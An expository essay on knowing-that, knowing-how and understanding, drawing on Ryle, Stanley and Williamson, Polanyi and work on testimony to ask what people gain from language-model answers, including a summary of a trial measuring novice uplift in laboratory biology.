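# Knowing That and Knowing How in Work Done with Language Models

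## Knowing that, knowing how and understanding

Philosophers distinguish between knowing that something is the case, knowing how to do something, and understanding why something is the case. A person can have one without the others. For example, an airline passenger may know that the plane is about to land but not know how to land it. The difference matters more in practice now that people get correct answers from language models to questions they could not have answered themselves, often with no way to check the answers.

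A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of text. Its developers then train it further so that its continuations answer questions or carry out instructions. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can search, write and run code, read the results and go on to the next step, sometimes for hours, before returning anything to the person who set the task.

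Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples of what various kinds of AI systems have achieved. Some diagnose diseases from X-ray images. AlphaFold 2, which is not a language model, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. In 2025 Deep Think, which Google developed from its language model Gemini, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for pre-university students. Language models have since begun to solve long-open problems. The mathematician Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, puts the price of a solution at a few thousand dollars of model use.

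Most cases are smaller. Suppose a bakery owner who cannot program asks a model for a script that reads the week's orders from a spreadsheet and works out how much flour to buy. The model writes a correct script, which she could not have written herself and cannot read. It is hard to say whether she has learned anything, and if so what kind of thing, without some definitions.

### Ryle's chess player

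Knowledge-that, also called propositional knowledge, is knowledge of a fact, which a person can state in a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of knowing that Turin is in Italy. Most philosophers hold that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it rests on something suitable, such as good evidence or a reliable process, so a lucky guess is not knowledge. Someone who reads a correct answer from a model may therefore still lack knowledge-that if they have no good ground for believing the answer.

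Knowledge-how, or know-how, is the knowledge a person has when they know how to do something. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, gives dancing the tango, riding a bike and solving a certain equation as examples. The last example shows that know-how can be entirely mental.

In *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, Dougherty traces the continuing discussion of knowing that and knowing how to one lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave in London as president of the Aristotelian Society. Ryle argued against the doctrine that people act intelligently only because they first consider some truth or rule about how to act. He gave the example of a clever chess player who tells a stupid player every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player accepts and memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he may still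 play badly.

Ryle expected his opponents, whom he called intellectualists, to answer that such a player does not "really" know the maxims. They would say that he has them by heart, as a schoolboy has the multiplication table, and that he would play well if he attended to them seriously during the game. Ryle replied that the player would probably not think of the right maxim when he needed it. If by luck he did, he might not see that it fitted the position on the board, or might see that it fitted and still not know what to do with it. A further maxim about when to use the first would raise the same difficulty. Conversely, a good cook may never have considered any general truths about cooking.

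Philosophers still dispute whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge, as Ryle thought, or a special kind of knowledge-that, as intellectualists hold, though intellectualists too generally grant that someone who can only recite is missing something. Julia Tanney warns, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, that Ryle gave "knowing how" and "knowing that" technical senses that ordinary English does not follow. We can say that a trained puppy knows how to sit on command, or that it knows that it should sit on command, and mean the same thing. So the grammar of a sentence is a poor guide to which kind of knowledge somebody has.

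A record of success does not establish that someone knows how to do something. Cath retells a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley in which Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to. She believes that her smoking annoys him, but it is actually the way she taps the cigarette packet. Susie can reliably annoy Joe, yet she does not know how to annoy him, because she is wrong about how she does it. Someone who uses a routine to get good results from a language model could be in Susie's position if they misunderstand why the routine works.

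### Understanding and testimony

Understanding is a grasp of why something is so and how it depends on other things. It is harder to get and harder to isolate than knowledge-that. Anyone can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, while knowing next to nothing about rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and predict how a change in one part will affect the rest. Being able to handle changed cases is the usual sign that a person understands. Avigad (2026) goes further in *Mathematical Understanding*, arguing that a theory of understanding in mathematics should be a theory of abilities.

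This brings understanding close to know-how, and philosophers disagree about how close. But people can know how to do something without understanding why it works. Aspirin was on sale for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked, yet doctors knew how to relieve a headache with it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the example in 2019 to introduce what he called intellectual debt, the stock of useful results that nobody can explain. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, applies the idea to language models. A student's essay or an analyst's report used to be a fair sign that its writer understood the subject, and O'Sullivan also asks what happens to a culture when it no longer is.

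The last term is testimony, which in everyday English refers to statements made in court. Fricker's *Testimony* explains that philosophers use it more widely, for gaining knowledge or belief by understanding and believing what others say or write in any setting. A traveller who hears from a stranger that the next train arrives at 4:15, and believes it, has learned the time by testimony.

A language model may not be able to testify. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out an influential definition by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, which requires the speaker to offer a statement as evidence and to have the competence or authority to make it. Many people doubt that a program can offer anything as evidence. Jennifer Lackey's account leaves more room, because it separates the speaker's side from the hearer's. The hearer's side requires only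 that someone reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying information, whatever the speaker intended. This seems to describe the baker who reads "this script adds up the flour" and believes it. A strict reader could still object that a program performs no act of communication, and would then have to treat the answer more like the reading on a fuel gauge. Either way, the baker depends on a source outside herself, and the broad sense of testimony covers her well enough.

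### Five ways to use a result

Near the end of his lecture, Ryle described a man who once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it as part of a list. When told how far Nettlebed, a village on the way, is from Henley, the man cannot say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. When he sees on a map that Banbury is about as far from Oxford as Henley is, he still cannot give the distance to Banbury or object when others get it wrong. Ryle thought we would say that such a man no longer knew the distance from Oxford to Henley. He called this the "museum-possession" of knowledge and contrasted it with "workshop-possession", which includes knowing how to use a fact to solve other problems.

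The man in the example fails to do at least five different things. It helps to separate them, because people who say that a result is or is not "usable" may have any of them in mind.

The baker *applies* the script when she runs it on Friday's spreadsheet and buys the flour. She doesn't need to know much to do this, though she does have to know which file to give the script and when.

She *adapts* it if she starts selling a rye loaf and changes the script to suit. She could instead ask the language model for a new script, which may serve her just as well, but then she has obtained a second result rather than adapted the first.

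*Noticing when it fails* is a different ability. One week an assistant enters the orders in dozens. The script is written for single loaves, so it prints a total that is far too low and gives no warning. The baker may well catch the error, even though she cannot read the code, because she knows roughly how much flour a hundred loaves take. She had this knowledge of baking before she asked for the script, and a newcomer to the trade using the same script would not have it.

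When her business partner asks why the flour bill has doubled, she has to *defend* the result. She might say that the script has been right every week so far, which defends her trust in the script. Or she might defend the total itself by explaining which orders went up and how much flour each loaf needs. A partner with money at stake could reasonably want that explanation.

Finally, she *builds on* the script if she makes it part of something larger, such as a forecast of next year's purchases.

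The uses do not form a hierarchy in which each requires the one below. A driver can hear that an engine sounds wrong but be unable to repair it. A mathematician can build on a published theorem by citing it, provided its conditions hold in the new case, without being able to defend any step of the proof. What a person needs also depends on the subject. A patient with a correct diagnosis may only have to take the tablets, while the physician in charge has to notice when a new symptom doesn't fit the diagnosis.

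### The claim in four steps

Many writers hold that someone in the baker's position has received less than it appears. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) gives nearly the whole argument, and it also uses a small program as its example. The paper starts from a materialist theory of knowledge, on which people come to understand things through practice and then through further practice that tests what they have learned. A user who receives a finished program has the product of this process without having gone through it. On this view, AI can help people get started, but it cannot supply the judgment, the ability to maintain the program or the responsibility that grow out of long practice.

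Collas similarly writes that the theorems and proofs machines now produce were always the "residue" of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the person may not notice what is missing because a fluent, finished answer gives them the experience of knowing without the work of judging.

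These writers differ in emphasis, and none of them sets the reasoning out as a formal argument. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. What a language model hands over is a set of statements.
2. Understanding does not come with the statements.
3. Without understanding, a person cannot use the result properly.
4. So expertise and responsibility cannot be handed over with the result.

Each step can fail on its own. The first might be wrong about what models produce. "Statements" may be the wrong word for a script, which is something like a recipe for a machine, and Ryle himself remarked that nobody can affirm or deny a cookery recipe. An agent may also do the job itself and hand over the finished work. It is also unclear what kind of knowledge a model's words reflect. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Ryle's distinction to the models themselves and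 finds that they can exhibit knowing-how without knowing-that, or the reverse, while their coherent prose hides which of the two they have.

The second step is a claim about what telling can achieve. The classicist and philosopher Myles Burnyeat held that a speaker can pass on a fact but does not normally pass on understanding by expressing it. Yet when a friend arrives late and explains "traffic", the listener seems to understand fully, at least if they already know about roads and cars. The step might therefore hold for some results and listeners but not others.

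The third step depends almost entirely on what "properly" means. If using a result properly includes all five uses, the step is nearly true by definition, because philosophers take adapting a result to a changed case as the sign of understanding. If it means only applying the result as given, the history of aspirin counts against the step.

The fourth step ties responsibility to expertise, but a person can have one without the other. A person might also lack expertise when the result arrives and acquire it later by working with the result. Responsibility can mean being able to give reasons for what one has done, or being liable when something goes wrong, and a company can owe damages for a fault that nobody in it understood. So even if the first three steps are sound, the conclusion could be false of one kind of responsibility and true of the other.

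## When instructions are enough to pass on a skill

A language model mostly gives people text. Some of it is a finished result, like the baker's script, but much of it tells the reader how to do something, such as reset a router or bone a fish. The reader may gain know-how, or may learn only facts about how other people do it. Which one happens depends on what written instructions can convey, a question philosophers were debating long before programs could write instructions.

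Cath's *Intellectualism and Testimony* gives one example where instructions are enough to pass on know-how and one where they aren't. If Bill tells Hannah that the door opens when she enters 4359 and pulls the handle up, she knows how to open the door. But if he tells her how to ride a bike, and she has never been on one, she still doesn't know how to ride. Bill's instructions may be just as accurate in both cases, and Hannah may trust them just as much.

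### Ryle's two arguments

Ryle's chess player, who has memorised every maxim and still plays badly, is the model for what philosophers call the sufficiency argument:

1. If knowing how to do something were a kind of knowledge-that, there would be some set of facts such that anyone who knew them would know how to do it.
2. Whatever facts we choose, a person could know them all and still not know how.
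3. So know-how is not a kind of knowledge-that.

Ryle argues against intellectualism, and philosophers call his position anti-intellectualism. Nearly all the dispute is about step 2. That step rests on examples, and an intellectualist can always answer that Ryle left out the crucial fact.

Ryle's regress argument is meant to rule out that answer. He describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher supplies a further truth: if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it, recites it along with the premises and still cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can keep adding such truths forever without helping the pupil see it. Ryle, who took the puzzle from Lewis Carroll, concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others, not having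 one more piece of information.

The general form of the argument starts from the doctrine Ryle opposed, that people must consider some truth before they can act intelligently:

1. Considering a truth is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. They may, for instance, think of a maxim that has no bearing on the case.
2. So, by the doctrine, they can consider it intelligently only if they have first considered some other truth.
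3. The same goes for that other truth, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

Ryle compared this to a world in which nobody has any money, where nobody could get a loan either.

Intellectualists have several replies. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room automatically uses their knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, without considering any proposition. If people can use a fact without first contemplating it, the regress never starts. Ryle's defenders can restate the argument in terms of using knowledge, since using a fact may always take some know-how. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Stanley objects that using know-how should then take further know-how, so Ryle faces a regress too. More recent versions of the regress argument focus on intelligence. A driver who remembers to check the blind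 spot when reversing has used the right piece of knowledge at the right moment, which looks like a skill even if she did not do it on purpose.

The regress probably does not refute intellectualism, but it supports a smaller point that is hard to dispute. Someone who follows instructions must at some stage just act on them, with no further instruction about how, so even the most detailed recipe relies on a cook who can already do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, this is close to what Ryle had in mind, because in this argument he used "knowledge-that" to mean considering recipes and other instructions meant to guide action.

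### Knowing a way to swim

Intellectualism was out of favour for half a century after Ryle. In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived it with an argument from grammar. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" is built like "Hannah knows where the keys are". She knows where the keys are if she knows of some place that the keys are there. Likewise, they argued, she knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle. This is knowledge of a fact, so they concluded that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, criticises their theory but finds this part hard to fault, because the premises come from standard work in linguistics that has nothing to do with know-how.

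The sufficiency argument is an objection to the theory. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truly tells a beginner that he could swim that way too. The beginner believes her, so he now knows that this is a way for him to swim. Yet he would fail a swimming test, and he might well drown if he fell in.

Stanley and Williamson foresaw the difficulty and replied that it matters how the beginner thinks of the fact, which philosophers call the mode of presentation. Pavese, in *Practical Representation*, compares a person who sees that there is a table in front of her with a person who only hears that there is. They know the same fact but represent it differently. Such a difference can affect what people do. In an example that Glick discusses, John sees in a mirror that a man's trousers are on fire but doesn't recognise the man as himself, so he doesn't yet reach for water.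 On Stanley and Williamson's view, the beginner thinks of the way of swimming only as something he can watch and point at, but knowing how to swim requires knowing the fact under a *practical* mode of presentation, as the swimmer does.

Many critics think that "practical mode of presentation" is just a label for whatever the beginner lacks. Noë's *Against intellectualism* (2005) denies that Stanley and Williamson gave any reason to take their proposal seriously. As Glick reports the objection, a person who can point to a way of cycling but cannot cycle is a counterexample to the theory, and the case is evidence for a special mode of presentation only if one already accepts the theory. Glick thinks this objection is hasty, since the argument from grammar is an independent reason to accept the theory.

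A woman who is hammering can think of her action as "doing *this*", in a way that an onlooker cannot. His own objection is that she may be able to have that thought only because she already knows how to hammer. The thought would then be a result of her know-how, so her know-how could not consist in it. The practical element also cannot simply be the feel of the movement. People know how to do calculations, which involve no movement, and a man who last wiggled his ears years ago may know how to do it without remembering what it feels like.

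Stanley later tried to do without practical modes. He suggested that a swimmer knows that she could swim that way in her present physical state. Knowing that she could do so after training is not enough for knowing how to swim, since a beginner can know that too. Glick has a counterexample to this suggestion as well. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, but her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that she could swim that way in her present physical state. She now has the knowledge that Stanley requires, but she would still go under in the pool.

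### Programs and primitive operations

If intellectualists need practical modes of presentation after all, they need an account of what these are. *Practical Senses* (Pavese, 2015) tries to explain them using computer programs as a model. Pavese (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, explains the motivation more plainly. The concept of red enables a person to tell red things from things of other colours. If concepts explain abilities like this, there might also be practical concepts that explain skills.

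A program determines a result by breaking a task into operations the machine can already perform, joined in ways it can also carry out. A machine that can add and count but not multiply cannot follow the instruction "multiply 7 by 5", but it can follow "start from zero and add 7, five times" and get 35. Both instructions accurately describe the same task, but only the second consists of operations this machine can perform. A machine with multiplication built in would not need the task broken down this way.

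On Pavese's account, a person represents a task practically when they represent all its parts, and how the parts fit together, through instructions they can carry out. Anyone who represents a task this way can therefore perform it, unlike the beginner at the poolside. Some philosophers doubt that the account covers skilled movement, because the brain doesn't seem to use concepts to control the muscles. Pavese replies that motor commands can have the structure of a program even when the person has no concept of the parts. The account doesn't fully resolve Glick's worry about what explains what, however, because it assumes that the person can perform the basic operations.

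For a practical purpose this hardly matters. Whatever know-how turns out to be, the comparison with programs yields a test of when written instructions are enough for a particular reader. Assuming that the instructions are correct, they are enough if:

- the reader can already carry out each step as written, which includes telling when to start it and when it is finished; and
- the reader can put the steps together in the right order and at the right speed.

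When a step is too hard, the writer can try to split it into smaller steps that the reader can manage. If no such steps exist, the reader will have to practise. The reader can usually try the steps separately before attempting the whole task. If success in the whole task were the only sign that someone could carry out the steps, we couldn't use that ability to predict whether instructions would be enough.

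In *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, Grimm (2019) gives instructions for phoning England from the United States: dial 011, then 44, then the number. Almost any adult can read digits and press keys in order, and speed doesn't matter. So a reader knows how to phone England, or nearly does, as soon as they have read the instructions. People in England usually write their phone numbers with a zero at the front, which a caller from abroad has to leave out. A reader who doesn't know this will dial every digit and not get through. A few more words are enough to fix the instructions, because the reader can already leave out a zero.

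Swimming is different, because a beginner can follow each instruction separately and still be unable to swim. One of Glick's descriptions of swimming is, roughly, to kick the legs like scissors while dragging the arms down and back through the water. The beginner can do the kicking on his bed, and he can move his arms correctly too. In the pool he has to do both at once while staying level and breathing at the right moments, and what he should do next depends on how the water is holding him up at that instant. "Raise your hips when they start to sink" doesn't help someone who cannot yet feel them sinking. Splitting that advice into smaller steps only produces more instructions that depend on what he cannot yet feel. Instructions are much more useful to a strong swimmer learning a new stroke, because staying level is already a single step for her.

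A language model has an advantage over a printed manual because somebody who gets stuck on step three can ask it for smaller steps. This should widen the range of things that people can learn from text, though it does little for someone learning to swim.

### Telling someone how

Philosophers have debated much the same question in work on testimony. Katherine Hawley began the discussion in 2010 by observing that people often can't get practical knowledge from books or lectures, because they need hands-on experience. Ted Poston used this observation to argue against intellectualism. If Bill knows how Obama will govern and tells Hannah, we readily conclude that she now knows too, but if he tells her how to ride a bike, we don't conclude that she now knows how to ride one. J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard add the case of a guitarist who explains a difficult riff to a friend, who believes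 the whole explanation but can't play the riff. These philosophers argue that know-how can't be knowledge of a fact, because people pass on facts easily by telling and skills only with difficulty.

In *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, Peet replies with the example of Sally, a tourist looking for a composer's house. A local tells her it is the red house on Bond Street. If she can get to Bond Street, she now knows how to find the house just from believing what the local told her.

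Poston had anticipated cases like this. In his example, an expert fisherman learns a new knot, the Bimini Twist, when a friend tells him how to tie it. Poston thinks the fisherman gains only a fact about how one ought to tie this knot, and that his existing skill with knots lets him tie it. Peet therefore imagines Bill, who has never tied a knot and hardly knows what one is. Someone he trusts tells him to fold a piece of string over itself, pass the end under the loop and pull tight. If Bill can follow each step and remember them all, he knows how to tie an overhand knot. One could object that Bill already had a general skill of following instructions with his hands, but by that standard hardly anybody ever learns to do anything new.

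Cath agrees that Hannah does not learn to ride a bike, but explains it differently. Bill knows, of a certain way of riding, that *he* can ride that way in his normal physical state, but Hannah would need to know that *she* can ride that way in hers. She can't, because she has never practised, so Bill cannot know that she can, let alone pass that knowledge on. In the door case, Hannah could already enter a code and pull a handle. The explanation fits the test well and does not use practical modes of presentation. However, it relies on Stanley's later account of what a skilled person knows, so Mary's memory loss is a problem for it too.

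Grimm thinks the contrast between facts and skills comes from a poor choice of examples. Philosophers have tended to suppose that a fact reaches the hearer whole, while a skill arrives in parts that the hearer has to assemble. Grimm compares this to the difference between giving somebody a corkscrew and giving them its pieces.

Against this, Grimm describes waiting at Paddington Station in London for a train to King's Cross. A voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed the train, and that people should go up one flight of stairs and exit to the left for a 205 bus. Everyone on the platform went up the stairs and found the bus. From two sentences, the crowd had learned how to get to King's Cross and, he adds, why the train was late. Yet telling someone a plain fact can fail to convey it. A person who has never studied linguistics learns very little from hearing that phonemes can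 take variant allophones. Grimm thinks the hearer always has to put some of the pieces together, and that telling works when the hearer is suitably "primed".

Being primed for a set of instructions is much the same as being able to carry out its steps. But Grimm may make facts and skills look more alike than they are. People mostly need a shared language to take in facts, and it prepares them for an enormous number of them. Time spent on a bicycle primes a person to ride one but doesn't help them play the guitar. So people can in principle pass on know-how in words, but with physical skills they usually fail. Cath takes a similar view in *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How*, arguing that words can easily give people information but can't easily give them abilities, and that both sides of the dispute about intellectualism can accept this.

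The teller's reliability may also matter. Suppose the local has no idea where the composer lived and sends Sally to a pretty red house he happened to notice, and by chance it is the right one. She would find the house, but Peet denies that she knows how to find it, because her success would be a fluke. He then imagines a city full of liars in which Sally happens to ask the one honest person who knows the way. Here he thinks she does know how to find the house, although she does not know *that* it is the red one, because she could easily have asked somebody else.

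These judgements are delicate, and not everyone shares them. Cath describes a case in which a computer error at the printer's puts correct instructions for changing a light bulb into one copy of a deliberately misleading manual. He thinks that someone who reads that copy learns how to change a bulb. Drawing on Hawley, he suggests that we judge know-how mainly by whether the person will succeed from now on, and knowledge-that by how the person came to hold the belief. If that is right, someone who gets a correct procedure from an unreliable language model may know how to do the job without knowing that the procedure is correct. Peet would probably disagree if the model's answer was only a lucky guess.

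### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

All these tellers have the right words available, but skilled people often don't. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the word "tacit" for knowledge that guides what people do but that they have not stated and perhaps cannot. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how we recognise it.

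Polanyi's best-known example is the bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean the curve has to be tighter at lower speeds. To a first approximation:

curvature = g tan θ / v²

Here θ is the angle of lean from the vertical, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed the curve must be four times as tight. Few cyclists know this formula, and nobody consults it while riding. Reading it doesn't help a beginner, because he can't steer a curve four times as tight on request. But an engineer designing a self-balancing bicycle could use it. So a rule may be tacit for the people who have the skill even though someone else can write it down.

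The sociologist Harry Collins showed that tacit knowledge matters even among people whose job includes writing up what they do. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. The design was in the journals, but Collins reported in 1974 that no laboratory had got the laser working from published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with someone who already had a working one. Contact with an intermediary who had never built one was not enough.

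Some of the knowledge that the unsuccessful laboratories lacked could have gone into a paper. Competing scientists sometimes answered questions but volunteered nothing more. In other cases, the builders didn't know what was important. For instance, one electrical lead had to be short. People who copied a working laser kept it short without thinking, because they mounted the heavy capacitors where the original had them. Someone who worked from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitors on the bench, which made the lead too long. Once the physicists understood this, they could pass it on in a single sentence. A language model that has learned from many builders' notes could plausibly supply missing sentences of this kind, though it is harder to see how it could supply the feel of riding a bicycle.

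### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory biology is reputed to depend on tacit knowledge, and researchers who worry about the misuse of biology want to know whether language models now help novices overcome that obstacle. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet, including YouTube and online textbooks, but no AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models.

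The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers told them the goal of each task but gave them no procedure, and trained them only in safety. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are consistent with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter of what it was without them, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

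The group with models did somewhat better on finer measures. In cell culture, which means keeping living cells growing in a dish, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the organisers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

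The trial measured what a model adds to everything already online, and the internet group had instructions too. We therefore cannot infer from the disappointing main result how far instructions in general can take a novice. Some of the evidence does fit an explanation based on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people pick up some techniques better by watching than by reading.

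The pattern across the tasks also suggests that tacit knowledge was not the main obstacle. The organisers had thought that cell culture would be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without one, and it is also the task with the clearest sign of benefit from the models. The models helped less with a task that required people to choose particular materials. They often recommended the wrong ones, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. The problem in that task was incorrect statements, which a more accurate model could fix without conveying anything tacit.

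How people used the models may also have held them back. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture. But those who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of the help models gave, while people without them came to think more highly of it.

The models in the trial are well over a year old as of December 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate what the most capable systems could do in the worst case. The work was also easier than it would be outside a trial, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

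Novices got much more out of models when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they answered about 5% of biology problems correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with a language model. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The model brought no improvement only on a set of long written answers, which scored 0.534 with it and 0.582 without.

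Part of the reason may be that a novice who gets working code from a model only has to submit it, which anyone can do. The scores are therefore poor evidence of know-how, because a novice can submit a correct answer without knowing how to produce the next one, and may not mind. Hawley, whose work Cath summarises, distinguished the apprentice, who wants to learn how to do something, from the client, who just wants it done, like someone calling a plumber. The novices at the computer could be clients, but those in the laboratory had to be apprentices because they had to do all the handling themselves.

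## What understanding adds to a correct answer

A correct answer may be all that a client needs, until something about the job changes. Suppose a librarian plans to survey a city library's many thousands of members about whether they would use it on Sundays. She asks a language model how many replies she needs, and it correctly answers 385. If she has good reason to trust the model, she now knows that she needs 385 replies. The model may add that 385 replies will usually put her result within five percentage points of the truth, so in a sense she also knows why. Many philosophers would still deny that she understands why she needs that many.

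### The house fire

The standard example comes from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the owner tells his young son so. The boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard thinks the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why. The boy counts as knowing why, on this view, since he knows that the house burned down because of the wiring.

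Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2015) reproduces a list by Alison Hills of the abilities that the boy lacks. Suppose that p is the fact to explain and q is the reason for it. According to Hills, a person who understands why p can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in their own words;
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason;
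5. give q as the explanation when they learn that p;
6. give the right explanation of a fact similar to p.

The boy can say "faulty wiring" when asked why the house burned down, but he could not warn a neighbour whose cables are fraying or suggest what might have set fire to a shed across the road. Someone who has only memorised an explanation will usually fail on similar cases.

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, puts the contrast into the notation of logic. Write K for "she knows that" and a colon for "explains". A person knows why p if there is some explanation t for which this holds:

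K(t : p)

In an earlier system of Wei's, she understands why p if there is also a second explanation, of why the first one explains p:

K(t₂ : (t₁ : p))

The boy has t₁, the wiring, but lacks t₂, which might be that a damaged cable gives off sparks that set fire to whatever is nearby. Wei's newer system adds degrees of understanding. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round it may understand the orbit by classroom standards, but not by those of an astrophysics seminar.

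On Burnyeat's view, the boy needs more than a second explanation, which his father could give him by telling him about the sparks. In a passage that Grimm quotes, Burnyeat says that a pupil can know on good authority that certain propositions prove a theorem without seeing how they fit together. Seeing that, he wrote, "is something one can only do for oneself". Linda Zagzebski agrees that people have to reach understanding with their own minds, and thinks that a good teacher can at best recreate the conditions in which it tends to arise. Similarly, you can believe that 7 and 5 *must* make 12 because someone told you so, but you have to see the necessity yourself. Ryle's pupil had the same trouble when he accepted every premise but could not see that the conclusion followed.

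### Knowledge of the right kind

In *Understanding and Knowing*, Sliwa (2014) draws the opposite conclusion from the house fire example. On this view, a person understands why something happened if and only if they know why it happened, and someone who understands it better simply knows more about it.

Father and son learn different things from the same sentence. The father already knows that people burn down houses for insurance money, that heaters can set fire to curtains and that smokers fall asleep with lit cigarettes, so he can rule out these causes when he learns that the wiring was to blame. The son may have wondered whether a witch did it, and perhaps learns only that nobody started the fire on purpose. If he has no idea what wiring is, he knows only that something adults call "faulty wiring" caused the fire. In that case, Sliwa argues, he doesn't know why the house burned down either.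 Hazlett adds in *Understanding and Testimony* that ordinary speech gives little support to Pritchard's view, since somebody who can't make sense of how wiring starts fires could quite naturally say that they don't really *know* why the house burned down.

This seems right about the boy, but "more knowledge" needs care. Suppose the librarian memorises a table that gives the number of replies for margins of five, three and two points. Her colleague knows only that halving the margin takes four times as many replies. The librarian knows more numbers, but her colleague understands the matter better and can work out the figure for four points if given the figure for five. Sliwa leaves open how to measure amounts of knowledge, but any measure that fits this case must give extra weight to knowledge of how one thing depends on another.

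Grimm has defended the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge, but that what a person knows is a relation of dependence in the world and not just a proposition describing it. Greco raises a difficulty for the traditional version of this view, that understanding something means knowing its causes. Nearly everyone agrees that people can pass on knowledge just by telling, so why should knowledge of causes be any different? Sliwa can answer that it isn't, and that how much understanding listeners gain depends on what they already know.

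Hills's list consists entirely of abilities, but Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding: not know-how* that understanding is not a form of know-how. In her view, constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions take the same kind of cognitive ability as ordinary knowledge-that, not the practical kind that goes with know-how. So one can accept that the boy lacks all six abilities without taking a side between Ryle and the intellectualists.

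Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding can come from luck. Hills describes a school that receives a batch of very inaccurate history textbooks. By chance, one pupil gets the only accurate copy, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why, because any other copy would have misled her. Someone who happens to get the one good explanation from a poor language model is in much the same position.

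Sliwa replies that "she understands why but doesn't know why" sounds like a contradiction. We also still say that a detective knows who committed the murder if she was lucky and spotted the decisive clue only because a spider walked over it. The comparison works best where a source sets out its evidence, as in Sliwa's own example of a surgeon who picks the one accurate medical journal from a stack and reads how a drug works. It works less well for a bare assertion, such as a one-line explanation from a model that is usually wrong, because the reader, unlike the detective, has no evidence to examine.

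### What an explanation can pass on

If Sliwa is right, telling people why something happened can give them some understanding of it. Boyd reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that understanding is knowledge, using an example from baseball. With a runner on third base and two batters out, the pitcher deliberately throws four bad pitches, which gives the batter a free trip to first base. When a spectator who knows a little about baseball asks why, a friend explains that this batter is very good, the next one is weak, and the pitcher needs only one more out to end the inning. One might object that the friend has supplied only pieces of knowledge, which the spectator must still put together.

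Boyd accepts that the spectator has to grasp the connections, but denies that this always takes further work. To play the early video game Pong, you move the paddle to hit the square. Almost anybody who makes sense of that sentence has already grasped all there is to grasp. Other things are easy only for people with the right background. An experienced boxer who has never faced a left-hander may need to hear only that it is like fighting a right-hander, except that she has to counter the left hand instead of the right. The new information fits into connections she had already grasped. Boyd does not think anyone can come to understand quantum mechanics this way.

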